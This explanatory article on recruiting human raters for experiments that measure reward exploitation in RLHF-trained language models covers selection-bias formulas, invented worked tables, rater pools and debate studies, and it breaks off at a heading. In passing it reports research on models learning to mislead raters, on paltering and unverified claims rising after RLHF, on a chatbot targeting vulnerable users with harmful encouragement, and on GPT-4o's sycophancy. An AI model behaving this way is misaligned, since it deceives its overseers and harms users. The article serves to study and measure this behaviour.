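# Recruitment and selection of human raters in experiments on feedback for language models

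## What a feedback experiment measures, and how the choice of raters changes it

Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, collect people's ratings of the models' answers. They use these ratings to train a model further and to find out whether a new version is better than the last. Both uses assume that raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. In a feedback experiment, people rate language model outputs so that researchers can measure how reliable the ratings are.

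The result depends on the raters. Crowdworkers, computer science students and professional editors will probably miss different errors. Within each group, the people who volunteer, pass the entry test and stay to the end may differ from the rest. Published results often give a single rate for "human evaluators", leaving the reader to work out who they were.

### How ratings train and test a model

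OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training step. Developers give the model a prompt, score its responses, and adjust the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The scores can reflect several things at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, says in its notice on model training that human reviewers judge several of the model's responses to the same prompt on criteria such as helpfulness and accuracy. When the scores come from people, or from a model that predicts people's ratings, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

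Most developers use a model of the ratings, because paying people to score every training output would cost too much. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual sequence, in which developers collect human ratings on a set of outputs, fit a "reward model" that imitates those ratings, and then train the language model to score well with the reward model. The reward model can learn the raters' mistakes. If raters prefer confident answers to hesitant ones regardless of accuracy, the reward model will tend to score confident answers higher, and training will produce more of them.

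OpenAI also uses ratings to test its models. Before a full release, it offers a candidate model to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, their choices in side-by-side comparisons and how they use the model. A weakness in human judgement can therefore affect the same model twice, first by shaping it in training and then by making the result look like an improvement in testing.

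### Exploitation, false positives and the measured change

Exploitation means that a model gains raters' approval for outputs that are wrong or lower in quality. It does not require intent. Training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more frequent, so if raters give high scores to answers with invented statistics, the model will produce more such answers.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses got the top evaluator rating of 5, a 48% increase over the same model before training. On a test set called Marketplace, four kinds of misleading language also became more common: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to mislead). On a second test set, about political neutrality, the four increases ranged from 4.1% to 9.8%.

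Higher approval can reflect either exploitation or real improvement in the model. To tell them apart, researchers need a gold label for each output, which is the answer they treat as correct when scoring a rater's judgement. According to Wen and colleagues, gold labels typically come from experts who work without a time limit, often with several experts per item. The ratings that developers collect in practice usually come from individuals in a hurry.

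Gold labels let researchers look at the wrong outputs alone and calculate the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that raters accept as correct. Suppose a rater accepts 12 of 40 wrong answers from a model before RLHF and 18 of 40 from the same model after RLHF. Her false positive rate rises from 30% to 45%, so the measured change is 15 percentage points. Wen and colleagues found increases of about 24 points on questions about long texts and 18 points on programming problems.

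Training can also change which questions a model gets wrong. Once a model can answer the easy questions, its remaining mistakes are on hard ones, which raters would struggle to judge anyway. The false positive rate could then rise even if the answers were no more misleading. Wen and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only the questions that both versions of the model got wrong. A rater can also get a perfect false positive rate of zero by rejecting every answer, so it makes sense to report how often raters reject correct answers as well.

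### From the rater pool to the final data

A feedback experiment can lose potential raters at each of five stages before their ratings enter the final average: the pool, sign-up, screening, the main task and the analysis. Annotation projects in which people label text for other purposes give some idea of how this happens.

The rater pool is the group from which the researcher recruits, such as the workers on a crowdwork platform or the students in a university course. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared human and machine labels for hate speech on TikTok. It recruited its annotators from Prolific, a platform that supplies paid research participants, and admitted only proficient speakers of German.

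The next stage, sign-up, also favours some people over others. To take part in an open web survey, a person must know that it exists, have internet access, reach the website and decide to fill in the form (Bethlehem, 2020, *Working with Response Probabilities*), and each of these conditions affects who takes part. *Hotter and Colder* (2025), a project on the sentiment and tone of Icelandic blog comments, recruited most of its 170 annotators through selected Facebook groups, with advertisements about the social benefit of detecting hate speech and toxic behaviour. More than a third of the annotators had a master's degree. Such advertisements probably attract people who already care about toxic speech and who may well label it differently from everyone else.

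Screening means removing raters by a rule, and it can happen before, during or after the main task. Prolific supplied eight annotators to the TikTok project, and six remained after the qualification stage. Screening can also create two groups of raters within one project. For *Beyond Prompts* (2026), a study of machine translation evaluation, 35 expert translators had to pass an editing test with fact-checking and then an interview. Another 82 people, the "assessors", received the same training materials but did not have to pass the editing test. An error rate from the experts describes people who can pass that test, so it shouldn't be expected to hold for the assessors.

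Some raters leave during the main task (attrition), and those who stay do unequal amounts of work. The annotators in *Hotter and Colder* made 113.7 annotations on average, but the median was 27.5, so a minority did much of the labelling. Participation also fell for later tasks.

The researcher removes more raters during analysis, for instance those who finished implausibly fast. Combining votes also affects the result, though less obviously. Suppose three raters judge each output independently and the researcher keeps only the majority verdict. If each rater accepts 30% of wrong answers before training and 45% after, the majority accepts 21.6% before and 42.5% after. Using the majority verdict increases the measured change from 15 points to about 21, even though the individual judgments are the same.

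A rater's chance of reaching the final data is the product of the chances at each stage. For example, someone in the pool with a 0.4 probability of signing up, 0.8 of passing screening, 0.7 of finishing and 0.9 of being kept in the analysis has an overall chance of about 0.2. If everyone has the same chance, the losses make the study smaller and its result noisier, but they do not shift the average in either direction. If the missing people would have judged differently from those who remain, the measured result can differ from the result for the people of interest. This difference is called a selection effect.

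### Naming the target population

Whether a selection effect exists, and how large it is, depends on the target population, which is the group whose judgement the experiment ought to describe. Feedback experiments have at least three plausible target populations, each suited to a different question.

A researcher who wants to know how much exploitation RLHF builds into a model should be interested in the paid annotators who supply the ratings. These annotators are an unusual group, so a careful cross-section of the American public would be the wrong sample. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers shape their models, describes the annotators whom Bai and colleagues at Anthropic hired for a 2022 project. Most came from Amazon's crowdwork marketplace, Mechanical Turk. They lived in the United States, held the platform's "master" qualification and were among its most prolific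 workers. Bai and colleagues did not filter them on agreement or other direct measures of label quality. About 80% were 45 or younger, and more than 70% had a degree.

Ordinary users are the right raters for measuring how often the people who rely on a model will believe its mistakes. They also matter for training, because developers sometimes use their clicks as a reward. Testing whether competent checking could catch the mistakes at all requires careful experts.

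Users and experts can disagree about the same model, as OpenAI found when it updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT in April 2025. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In a trial before release, the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it, while some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The trial may have accurately measured what users would approve of, but it was poor evidence of whether the model had improved, and a larger sample of users would not have fixed that.

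### Why showing both models to each rater is not enough

A good feedback experiment shows each rater outputs from the model before training and from the model after it, without saying which is which. The reason is that people differ in leniency. Imagine that careful raters, who accept 30% of wrong answers, judge only the old model, while credulous raters, who accept 90% of the new model's wrong answers, judge only the new one. The apparent change is 60 points, even if no single rater's own rate would have risen by more than 30. When every rater judges both models, each person serves as their own point of comparison and fixed differences in leniency cancel out. (Assigning raters to the two models at random achieves the same on average, with more noise.)

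Random assignment allows a fair comparison among participants, but it does not make them resemble the target population. Andrews and Oster (2017), in *A Simple Approximation for Evaluating External Validity Bias*, illustrate this with an experiment at a Chinese firm. The firm asked its workers to volunteer for a trial of working from home, then randomly chose which eligible volunteers would do so. Productivity rose substantially. This is sound evidence about the volunteers, but it may not hold for the whole workforce, because volunteers differed from other workers in traits such as commuting time and plausibly also in their ability to motivate themselves.

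The average effect among participants and the average effect in the target population are separate quantities. *Sensitivity Analysis in the Generalization of Experimental Results* (Huang, 2022) defines them as the sample average treatment effect and the population average treatment effect. In a feedback experiment, the treatment is RLHF, and a rater's individual effect is the change measured for that rater.

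### The selection formula

The gap between the two averages has a simple form. Let d be a rater's measured change and p that rater's probability of ending up in the data, and let E stand for the average over the target population. People with a high p appear in the data more often, so the average change there is a weighted one:

average in the data = E[d × p] / E[p]

error = E[d × p] / E[p] − E[d] = (E[d × p] − E[d] × E[p]) / E[p] = Cov(d, p) / E[p]

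Cov(d, p) is the covariance, which is positive when raters with larger changes are more likely to take part and negative when they are less likely. The formula describes a large sample; in a small one, chance adds noise on top. It also assumes that everyone who takes part belongs to the target. Andrews and Oster prove an equivalent result for randomised trials, and Bethlehem gives an approximate version for surveys, in which the covariance appears as a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations:

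error ≈ correlation of p and d × standard deviation of p × standard deviation of d / average p

The error is zero if any of the three factors in the numerator is zero. Even very uneven participation therefore causes no error if the people who don't take part would have shown the same change on average as those who do.

Low participation leaves room for a large error but does not by itself cause one, although Bethlehem warns that low response rates lead to large biases. Halving everyone's chance of taking part, p, halves both the covariance and the average, so the error stays the same. Bethlehem calculates the largest possible error as the standard deviation of the quantity of interest times the square root of (1/average p − 1). With a response rate of 60%, the limit is about 0.8 standard deviations. For a Dutch web survey that some 170,000 of 12.8 million adults completed, it is 8.6. A feedback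 experiment with 100 raters from a platform of 100,000 has an average p of 0.001 and a limit of more than 31 standard deviations. That limit is too high to rule out any realistic error, so the researcher has to argue from knowledge of who takes part.

How much the change varies between people also matters, and it may vary a great deal. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on approval from users simulated by a language model. Even when only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to identify them from cues in the conversation and gave it to them, while treating the others appropriately. Real raters may not behave like the simulated ones, and an experiment that shows everybody the same prepared outputs would not reproduce the targeting, but the study still shows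 that an effect can be concentrated in a small minority. Suppose 2% of a population have a measured change of 50 points and everyone else has none, so the true average is 1 point. A random sample of 50 raters has a 36% chance of including none of the 2%, in which case the measured change is zero. If the vulnerable people are also half as likely as others to sign up, the expected result falls to about half a point, however large the sample is.

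The formula also applies when raters submit different numbers of ratings. When researchers average over ratings instead of raters, someone who submits 200 ratings counts ten times as much as someone who submits 20. In that case p stands for the expected number of ratings from each person, and the error depends on whether the busiest raters are easier or harder to mislead than the others.

### An invented pool of raters

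The invented numbers below describe a target population with three kinds of people. Careful raters make up 70% and accept some wrong answers, and more after the model is trained with RLHF. Credulous raters make up 20% and accept most wrong answers before RLHF and nearly all afterward. The remaining 10% approve everything, perhaps to finish quickly. Compared with careful raters, people in this last group are twice as likely to end up in the data, and credulous raters are half as likely.

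| Type of rater | Share of pool | False positive rate before | False positive rate after | Measured change | Chance of taking part | Share of sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 70% | 30 | 45 | 15 | 0.2 | 70% |
| Credulous | 20% | 60 | 90 | 30 | 0.1 | 10% |
| Approves everything | 10% | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0.4 | 20% |
| Whole pool | 100% | 43 | 59.5 | 16.5 | 0.2 on average | |
| Expected sample | | 47 | 60.5 | 13.5 | | 100% |

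The pool's rate before training is 0.7 × 30 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.1 × 100 = 43%. After training it is 59.5%, so the true change is 16.5 points. Each type's share of the pool times its chance of taking part is 0.14, 0.02 and 0.04, which add up to 0.20, so the three types make up 70%, 10% and 20% of the sample. The sample's rate goes from 47% to 60.5%, a change of 13.5 points.

The formula gives the same answer. The average of d × p is 0.14 × 15 + 0.02 × 30 + 0.04 × 0 = 2.7. The average change times the average chance of taking part is 16.5 × 0.2 = 3.3. The covariance is therefore 2.7 − 3.3 = −0.6, and dividing it by 0.2 gives an error of −3 points.

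The measured false positive rate is 4 points too high before training and 1 point too high after, so the measured change is 3 points too low. A reader of this study would think raters somewhat more gullible than they are, and RLHF somewhat less harmful.

In this example the share of careful raters happens to be right, and the whole error arises because a tenth of the sample are people who approve everything, in place of credulous people. Before training, these people have a false positive rate of 100% instead of 60%, which adds 4 points to the average. After training, the difference is between 100% and 90%, which adds only 1 point. People who approve everything raise the average at both measurements, but their own rate cannot rise any further, so they make the measured change smaller. Raters who answer by coin flip also make it smaller, because their expected false positive rate is 50% at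 both measurements.

### Level and change need separate checks

The selection formula also applies to levels, with the false positive rate in place of d. The error in the change is the error in the rate after training minus the error in the rate before it, which here is 1 − 4 = −3. If selection shifts both rates by the same amount, the errors cancel and the change is right even though both levels are wrong. A study can also measure one level accurately and still get the change badly wrong. Researchers therefore need to defend a claim such as "raters accept 60% of this model's wrong answers" differently from the claim that training raised the rate by 13.5 points.

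Whether the sample misstates the starting level or the change more depends on the population the researcher wants to describe. Suppose that population is careful experts who behave exactly like the careful raters in the table. Their rate goes from 30% to 45%. The sample's starting level of 47% is 17 points too high, but its change of 13.5 points is only 1.5 points too small. Now suppose the population is ordinary users, of whom 50% are careful, 40% are credulous and 10% approve everything. Their rate goes from 49% to 68.5%. The same sample's starting level is only 2 points too low, but its change is 6 points short of the true 19.5.

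Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, found a similar split in a simulation about offensive tweets. Half of their simulated population was less inclined to see offence than the other half. When they trained classifiers on labels from unbalanced rather than balanced groups of annotators, the predicted probabilities matched the population's views less closely, and the mismatch grew as the two halves differed more. A standard accuracy score hardly differed between balanced and unbalanced groups, so checking accuracy alone would have missed the effect of the choice of annotators.

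Eckman and colleagues borrow weighting from survey research: each rater's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. In the invented sample, careful raters would keep a weight of 1, credulous raters would get 20/10 = 2, and those who approve everything would get 10/20 = 0.5. These weights exactly restore the pool's rates of 43% and 59.5%, and therefore the change of 16.5 points. In the simulation, duplicating labels from the under-represented group largely corrected the predicted probabilities for offensive language. For hate speech, a much rarer label, it helped only on tweets the annotators disagreed on.

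Weighting requires researchers to know each rater's group, but they usually have data on traits such as age and education, not on credulity. According to Huang, weighting by such traits works if, among people with the same recorded traits, taking part is unrelated to the size of the effect, and if everyone in the target population has some chance of taking part. If a study excludes a group completely, weighting cannot correct for its absence. Huang adds that in practice researchers cannot know whether they have recorded all the traits that matter.

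Andrews and Oster offer a way to judge how much a correction might have missed. Suppose that weighting the invented sample by age and education moves the estimate from 13.5 to 14.5 points. If those traits account for a third of the covariance between taking part and the measured change, the full correction is roughly three times as large, which brings the estimate to 16.5. The approximation is most accurate when participation is close to random. The experiment cannot measure the one-third share, so the researcher has to defend it using what they know about the pool and people's reasons for joining the study.

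## Choosing between crowdworkers, students, professional annotators and experts

Researchers have to understand what a pool's members know, what earns them money, and whom they resemble in order to defend an assumption about who takes part. Feedback experiments can draw on seven kinds of pool, which differ less in price than one might expect.

### Seven pools

Open crowdwork platforms let almost anyone with an account do small tasks for small payments. The best known is Mechanical Turk, where Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer paid workers $0.20 to rate a short story on four qualities, expecting this to come to at least $14 an hour (*The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, 2021). Crowdworkers know roughly what the general public knows, and they earn more by finishing faster. They are a sensible stand-in for the annotators in early RLHF projects, such as the Mechanical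 Turk workers Bai and colleagues hired at Anthropic.

Researchers can pay crowdworkers extra for correct answers. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid $0.15 per question plus $0.40 for each correct answer, so a worker who got 65% right would make about $16.40 an hour. A bonus like this probably makes workers read more carefully. It also makes them less like the annotators who supply training data, because developers often have no answer key for awarding such a bonus.

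Vetted research platforms, such as Prolific and CloudResearch, recruit people specifically for paid studies. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that Mechanical Turk has fallen out of favour in the last few years as these platforms offered better quality controls. Most of the platforms' members have no special knowledge of the subject being studied. They are probably the cheapest plausible stand-in for ordinary chatbot users, but they chose to sign up for paid research. Langer (2026) quotes advice from the American Association for Public Opinion Research that researchers should avoid calling such volunteer panels representative, and that reporting a margin of sampling error for them is misleading.

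Students are convenient for university researchers, who can offer them hourly pay or course credit. What students know depends on their field of study. Computer science students can check code that most Prolific members could not read, so they are a fair model of competent non-specialists. But researchers do not always find out what students know. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) quotes a complaint that translation research relies on students and amateurs whose language skills are undefined or self-rated.

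Freelancers apply for a job on a marketplace such as Upwork, and the researcher reads their applications before hiring. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid freelancers $2 per article for a judgement and a written explanation, which came to about $15 to $30 an hour. Freelancers have a reputation to protect, and they often have relevant work experience. They can represent a developer's skilled paid annotators if the researcher hires for the same skills.

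Professional annotators rate model outputs as their regular job, either for a developer or for a company that sells annotation. They know the rating guidelines and have seen many model outputs, though they may know little about the subject of a given answer. Their employers probably reward speed and consistency with the guidelines. Professional annotators are the closest match for a study of what RLHF builds into current models, but outside researchers usually have to hire them through a vendor. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) recruited through Pareto, an annotation platform that finds people by referral, and used more than a thousand hours of annotators' time. At $20 an hour, that would cost over $20,000.

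Subject experts represent the most careful checking a developer could realistically buy, and their pay varies with the subject. *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023) paid certified English teachers $140 each to rate 200 stories, or at least $28 an hour. Doctors and senior programmers would presumably cost more.

On public comparison sites, a visitor asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one. Voters get free use of the models instead of pay. They represent people who enjoy trying out chatbots, and their preferences are the ones a developer would satisfy by climbing the site's ranking. Their votes are hard to use for measuring false positives, because the questions visitors make up have no gold labels, and the researcher knows little about who voted.

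Crowd ratings can cost more than their initial price suggests because some have to be discarded. Karpinska and colleagues collected three ratings of each of 200 stories from each of three groups. This cost $144 ($0.24 per rating) for Mechanical Turk workers, $187.50 ($0.31) for English teachers they knew, and $262.50 ($0.44) for English teachers on Upwork. Filtering out workers who read implausibly fast removed 42% of the crowd ratings on average. Each remaining crowd rating therefore cost about $0.41, more than a rating from the teachers they knew.

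### Different raters on the same outputs

One of the clearest comparisons of rater pools comes from machine translation. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), crowdworkers and professional translators scored ten translations of the same news texts from a 2020 competition. Most of the translations were by machines and some were by people. Both groups used the same scale from 0 to 6 and could see the whole document. There were 276 crowdworkers for English to German and 70 for Chinese to English, and six professionals for each language pair. The averages below come from the paper's scores for each system.

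| Translations | Crowdworkers | Professionals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, two standard human translations | 5.26 | 5.03 | 0.2 |
| English to German, seven machine systems | 5.00 | 3.68 | 1.3 |
| Chinese to English, two human translations | 5.06 | 4.32 | 0.7 |
| Chinese to English, eight machine systems | 5.01 | 3.98 | 1.0 |

In German, crowdworkers and professionals scored the human translations almost the same, but crowdworkers scored the machine output, which had more errors, higher than professionals did. In Chinese to English, professionals gave lower scores to both, with a larger gap for the machine output. Leniency towards flawed output produces false positives, so these results suggest that crowdworkers would have a higher false positive rate than professionals. The results don't show how much higher, because the raters gave quality scores rather than deciding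 whether to accept or reject each translation.

The professionals rated every sentence three times and the crowdworkers only once. Extra ratings reduce noise but wouldn't lower an average by more than a point. Freitag and colleagues also report that the competition's official ranking differed dramatically from a ranking based on professionals' detailed error counts. That result is weaker evidence about the choice of pool, because the rating method changed along with the raters.

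The crowdworkers ranked the seven German machine translation systems in almost the same order as the professionals did, with one neighbouring pair swapped. But their scores spanned only 0.26 points from the best system to the worst, compared with 0.63 for the professionals' scores. A crowd might therefore correctly find that a new model is worse than an old one but understate the difference. Crowds can also get the order wrong. For Chinese to English, the crowdworkers' top machine system, which they scored above both human translations, ranked fifth of eight in the professionals' scores.

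In an earlier study of 11 languages by Castilho and colleagues (2017), described in *A Set of Recommendations*, crowdworkers again gave machine translations higher scores than professionals did, and they made very few corrections. Castilho and colleagues argued that people without translation training miss subtle differences and tend to accept sentences that are hard to fix. Evidence from other kinds of text is consistent with this. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021) reports that untrained evaluators mostly attended to surface features such as fluency. According to *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation methods, crowdworkers struggle to judge whether a text is useful or repetitive, although they can judge some other qualities. If raters rely on fluency, a model can get higher scores by becoming more fluent without becoming more accurate.

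The way researchers set up a task can account for part of an apparent difference in expertise. Karpinska and colleagues compared how Mechanical Turk workers and three English teachers rated 200 stories by people and 200 by GPT-2, an early language model whose stories often strayed from the prompt. On a five-point scale for relevance to the prompt, the teachers scored the human stories 1.28 points higher. When workers saw only one kind of story, the gap was 0.02 to 0.27 points, depending on the day.

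The same three teachers rated both the human and GPT-2 stories, a week apart, but each crowdworker could join only one experiment, so only the teachers could compare the two kinds. When Karpinska and colleagues showed new crowdworkers a human story and a GPT-2 story together, the gap in relevance ratings between the two rose to 0.79 points. This closed roughly half of the distance between crowdworkers and teachers without recruiting from a different pool. In a feedback experiment, showing every rater both models' outputs should help in the same way.

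These studies tested models that are now outdated. GPT-2's stories had faults that a teacher could spot immediately, and the competition's translation systems date from 2020. Crowdworkers and experts will probably still differ in the same direction when they rate current models, but the size of the difference may change. If a model's errors become subtle enough, experts will start to miss them too, and the difference could shrink.

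### Familiarity with AI

People from one platform can differ as much as people from different platforms. Russell and colleagues hired nine freelancers from Upwork, all native English speakers, gave them 60 articles, half written by people and half by GPT-4o, and asked which were machine-written. The four who never used language models, or used them only for tasks other than writing, did little better than chance. They identified 56.7% of the machine-written articles and wrongly flagged about half of the human-written ones. The five who often used language models for writing identified 92.7% of the machine-written articles and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human-written ones.

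This result is more convincing than the small numbers suggest because of how Russell and colleagues found the five. One of their first five recruits, who edited machine-written text every day, got nearly everything right. They then looked for four more people with a similar background, and all four did about as well on the same articles. Had they tested dozens of people and kept the top scorers, luck could explain part of the result. The less experienced freelancers were also confident, averaging 4.03 out of 5 against 4.39 for the five, so asking raters how sure they felt would have been a poor way to find the good ones.

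Skill with one model did not always carry over to another. One of the five scored 86.7% on GPT-4o but only 16.7% on o1-pro, a reasoning model that OpenAI released during the study, while the other four stayed at 90% or above. Newer models have been released since that work appeared in January 2025.

Recognising machine-written text is also a different task from recognising a wrong answer. Someone who edits chatbot prose all day may have learned to distrust fluent paragraphs that cite no source, or to trust chatbots because they are usually right. It makes sense to ask raters how often they use language models and for what, and to report the false positive rate by group. Raters' experience with chatbots also affects how well they represent the target population. Annotation staff see model outputs all day, so people who have never used a chatbot would represent them badly even if age and education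 matched.

### The debate studies

Four studies of debate come closer to feedback experiments, because people in each study faced persuasive arguments for wrong answers. In a debate, one side argues for the right answer and the other for a wrong one, and a judge decides. The studies' results seem to conflict, although all four used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts (mostly science fiction stories in these experiments).

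| Study | Judges | Access to the story | Arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, single-turn | 194 Mechanical Turk workers | 90 seconds | One per side, by hired writers | No gain from arguments |
| Parrish and colleagues, two-turn | 16 Upwork freelancers | Up to 5 minutes per judgement | One per side plus counter-arguments, by hired writers | No gain from arguments |
| Michael and colleagues | 19 students and researchers | Only passages that debaters quoted | By people, as many rounds as the judge wanted | 84% correct with debate, 74% with one adviser |
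| Khan and colleagues | 21 annotators from Pareto | Only passages that debaters quoted | By language models, three rounds | 88% correct with debate, 78% with one adviser |

The selection of judges became stricter from one study to the next. For the single-turn study, 400 Mechanical Turk workers with good records took a reading test. Of these, 249 passed and 194 took part. For the later study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) received 144 applications on Upwork. They rated 56 applicants as strong and hired 32, favouring teachers, writers and lawyers over programmers and doctors. After a pilot, they kept the more accurate half.

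For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team, six members of their own research team and a master's student with experience of legal argument. All 19 took turns as debaters and judges, so the judges knew from practice how to defend a wrong answer. Khan and colleagues trained 30 annotators and kept 21, based on their agreement with each other and the quality of their explanations. They deliberately did not select judges for accuracy, because the research was about supervising models on questions whose answers nobody knows.

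Better judges may not fully explain why debate worked for Michael and colleagues, because their study differed in other ways from the two by Parrish and colleagues. In those earlier studies, judges could search the story themselves, so they had less need of the arguments. Michael and colleagues hid the story, let judges question the debaters, and let debates run until the judge was satisfied. They suspect that the prospect of another round discouraged lying, and they warn that their accuracy figures are not comparable with the earlier ones.

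The studies also made different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help a person who already has the text and some relevant excerpts. In the two-turn study, when the incentive to abstain was weak, judges' first answers were correct 74.8% of the time without arguments and 72.8% with them. Michael and colleagues, like Khan and colleagues, compared debate with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Debate could be better than one unreliable adviser and still not help someone who can consult the text, so all four results could be true of the same judges.

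Some evidence within the studies also counts against an explanation based on raters alone. When Parrish and colleagues moved from crowdworkers to selected freelancers and added counter-arguments, the arguments still did not help. In the experiments of Michael and colleagues, a human adviser arguing for the wrong answer fooled the judges 40% of the time, while GPT-4 in the same role fooled the same pool of judges only 13% of the time.

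Measuring how much the choice of judges affects results would require giving Mechanical Turk workers and debate students the same protocol and the same questions. Feedback experiments need the same kind of comparison. If one study measures a change of 20 points with crowdworkers and another measures 5 with experts, the difference could come from the time limit, the questions or the model rather than the raters.

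### Data quality across platforms

Apart from expertise, platforms differ in how carefully their participants respond and how closely they resemble the wider population. *Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples*, a 2026 study with 13,053 participants, measured both. Samples with demographic quotas were closer to the population, even on traits other than demographics, but their members often responded less carefully or honestly. Two attention checks near the start improved response quality without making the samples less representative.

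According to a summary on Fabio Giglietto's website, the nine-sample study found that Prolific and CloudResearch's Connect were in the top group for response quality. Lucid and unfiltered Mechanical Turk were in the bottom group, though Lucid was among the most representative. About 70% of respondents on Lucid and Forthright, another quota-based platform, used mobile devices, compared with under 10% elsewhere. Small screens would probably be a bigger problem for a feedback experiment with long answers than for a survey. The data are from 2022 and 2023, so the ranking may have changed.

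The same summary reports that a well-known effect of question wording appeared on every platform, but differences in that effect by party, race and age appeared only in the more representative samples. Weighting the other samples did not reveal these differences. By analogy, a platform that estimates the average measured change well might still not show which users are most exposed to exploitation.

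Bad data can also have a direction. The Association for Psychological Science describes research by Leib Litman, a cofounder of CloudResearch, and colleagues into Mechanical Turk accounts with a history of poor data. Most seemed to belong to people rather than bots. Shown pictures of objects such as an aubergine, 96% of the respondents gave the Indian English name, although researchers often restrict studies to other countries. They also answered yes more often than no, perhaps to qualify for more studies. (Mechanical Turk also had by far the highest failure rate on tests for AI agents in a 2026 comparison with Prolific and CloudResearch.)

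In a feedback experiment, raters who tend to say yes will tend to accept wrong answers. Justin Sulik, a psychologist whom the association interviewed, expects 5% to 10% of online data to be junk, depending on the platform. If a tenth of the raters approved everything and the rest behaved like the careful raters in the hypothetical pool above, the measured rate of accepting wrong answers would start 7 points too high, and the measured change would be 1.5 points too low. This much bad data would seriously distort a claim about how gullible people are, but it would not hide a large effect of training.

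### Experts or ordinary raters

The argument for using experts is that they show how many of a model's errors careful checking can catch. If a careful specialist accepts 15% of the model's wrong answers and an ordinary annotator accepts 55%, most of the errors are detectable, and the developer could remove many of them from the training signal by paying for better raters. If both accept 55%, better raters won't help, and the developer needs another method, such as debate or automatic checks. An experiment with only ordinary annotators cannot distinguish these cases.

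The argument for using ordinary raters is that a model learns from whatever ratings it is given. In the study by Freitag and colleagues, German crowdworkers rated human translations only a quarter of a point above machine translations, while professionals saw a gap of 1.35 points. The crowd's scores are a bad measure of the translations' true quality, but they are the right data for studying what a reward model would learn from that crowd. Such a model would learn little about the difference between human and machine translations.

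Experts and ordinary annotators differ in more than how noisy their ratings are. The model in a typical feedback experiment is trained on ordinary annotators' ratings, so the experts' low false positive rate shows how well they catch errors that the model learned to get past other people. A model trained on experts' ratings might learn to exploit the experts too, so the measured rate is probably a lower bound on the false positive rate they would have with such a model.

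Experts who serve as raters should not have written the gold labels. Their ratings would be compared with their own earlier judgements, so they would look nearly perfect whatever the model did.

### Choosing a pool and running two side by side

Researchers should choose a pool that suits the population they want to study, and let the budget determine only the number of raters. For a claim about what RLHF rewards, the best raters are annotation staff, or freelancers hired and paid in the same way, without bonuses for accuracy. For a claim about users, a vetted platform with quotas and early attention checks is a reasonable start, and raters should be free to look things up if users are. For a claim about what careful checking can catch, researchers need specialists with enough time to check. Students are useful for pilots and for tasks their course has prepared them for. Open crowdwork makes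 most sense when crowdworkers are the population being studied.

Many projects aim to measure both what training rewards and what errors checking could catch. For these, it is worth running a pool of annotators and a pool of experts at the same time, with the same outputs, instructions, interface and time limit. Every rater should judge answers from both the model before RLHF and the model after it. In an invented example, 60 annotators and eight experts each judge 40 answers from each model, half of them wrong.

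| Pool | False positive rate before | False positive rate after | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 annotators | 35 | 55 | 20 |
| 8 experts | 15 | 20 | 5 |
| Difference | 20 | 35 | 15 |

After training, the model gets wrong answers past annotators, the kind of people who trained it, an estimated 20 points more often. The increase is only 5 points among experts, which suggests that a specialist would notice most of the additional errors annotators miss. Better raters might prevent the 15-point difference, although a model trained on experts' ratings could learn to exploit the experts instead.

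The 15-point difference is uncertain because there are only eight experts. Suppose the measured change has a standard deviation of 20 points among annotators and 14 among experts. The standard error of the difference is then √(20²/60 + 14²/8) ≈ 5.6 points, so the margin is about 11 points either way. At $0.24 per rating for annotators and $2 for experts, the study costs $1,152 for annotators and $1,280 for experts.

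Spending more on the cheaper pool would hardly help. Raising the number of annotators to 600 would cost another $10,368 and reduce the margin only to about 10 points. Hiring eight more experts would cost another $1,280 and reduce it to about 9. Asking the same eight experts to judge more answers would help up to a point, but it cannot average out differences between the experts. One of the five experts in Russell and colleagues' study suddenly failed on a new model, and in a group that small, one person can shift the average a lot.

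## Who signs up, who does most of the rating and who leaves

After a researcher chooses a pool and posts a task, people decide whether to take it, how many answers to judge and when to stop. If any of these decisions is related to how easily a person is misled, the result can be wrong even when the pool was well chosen.

### Titles, slogans and topics

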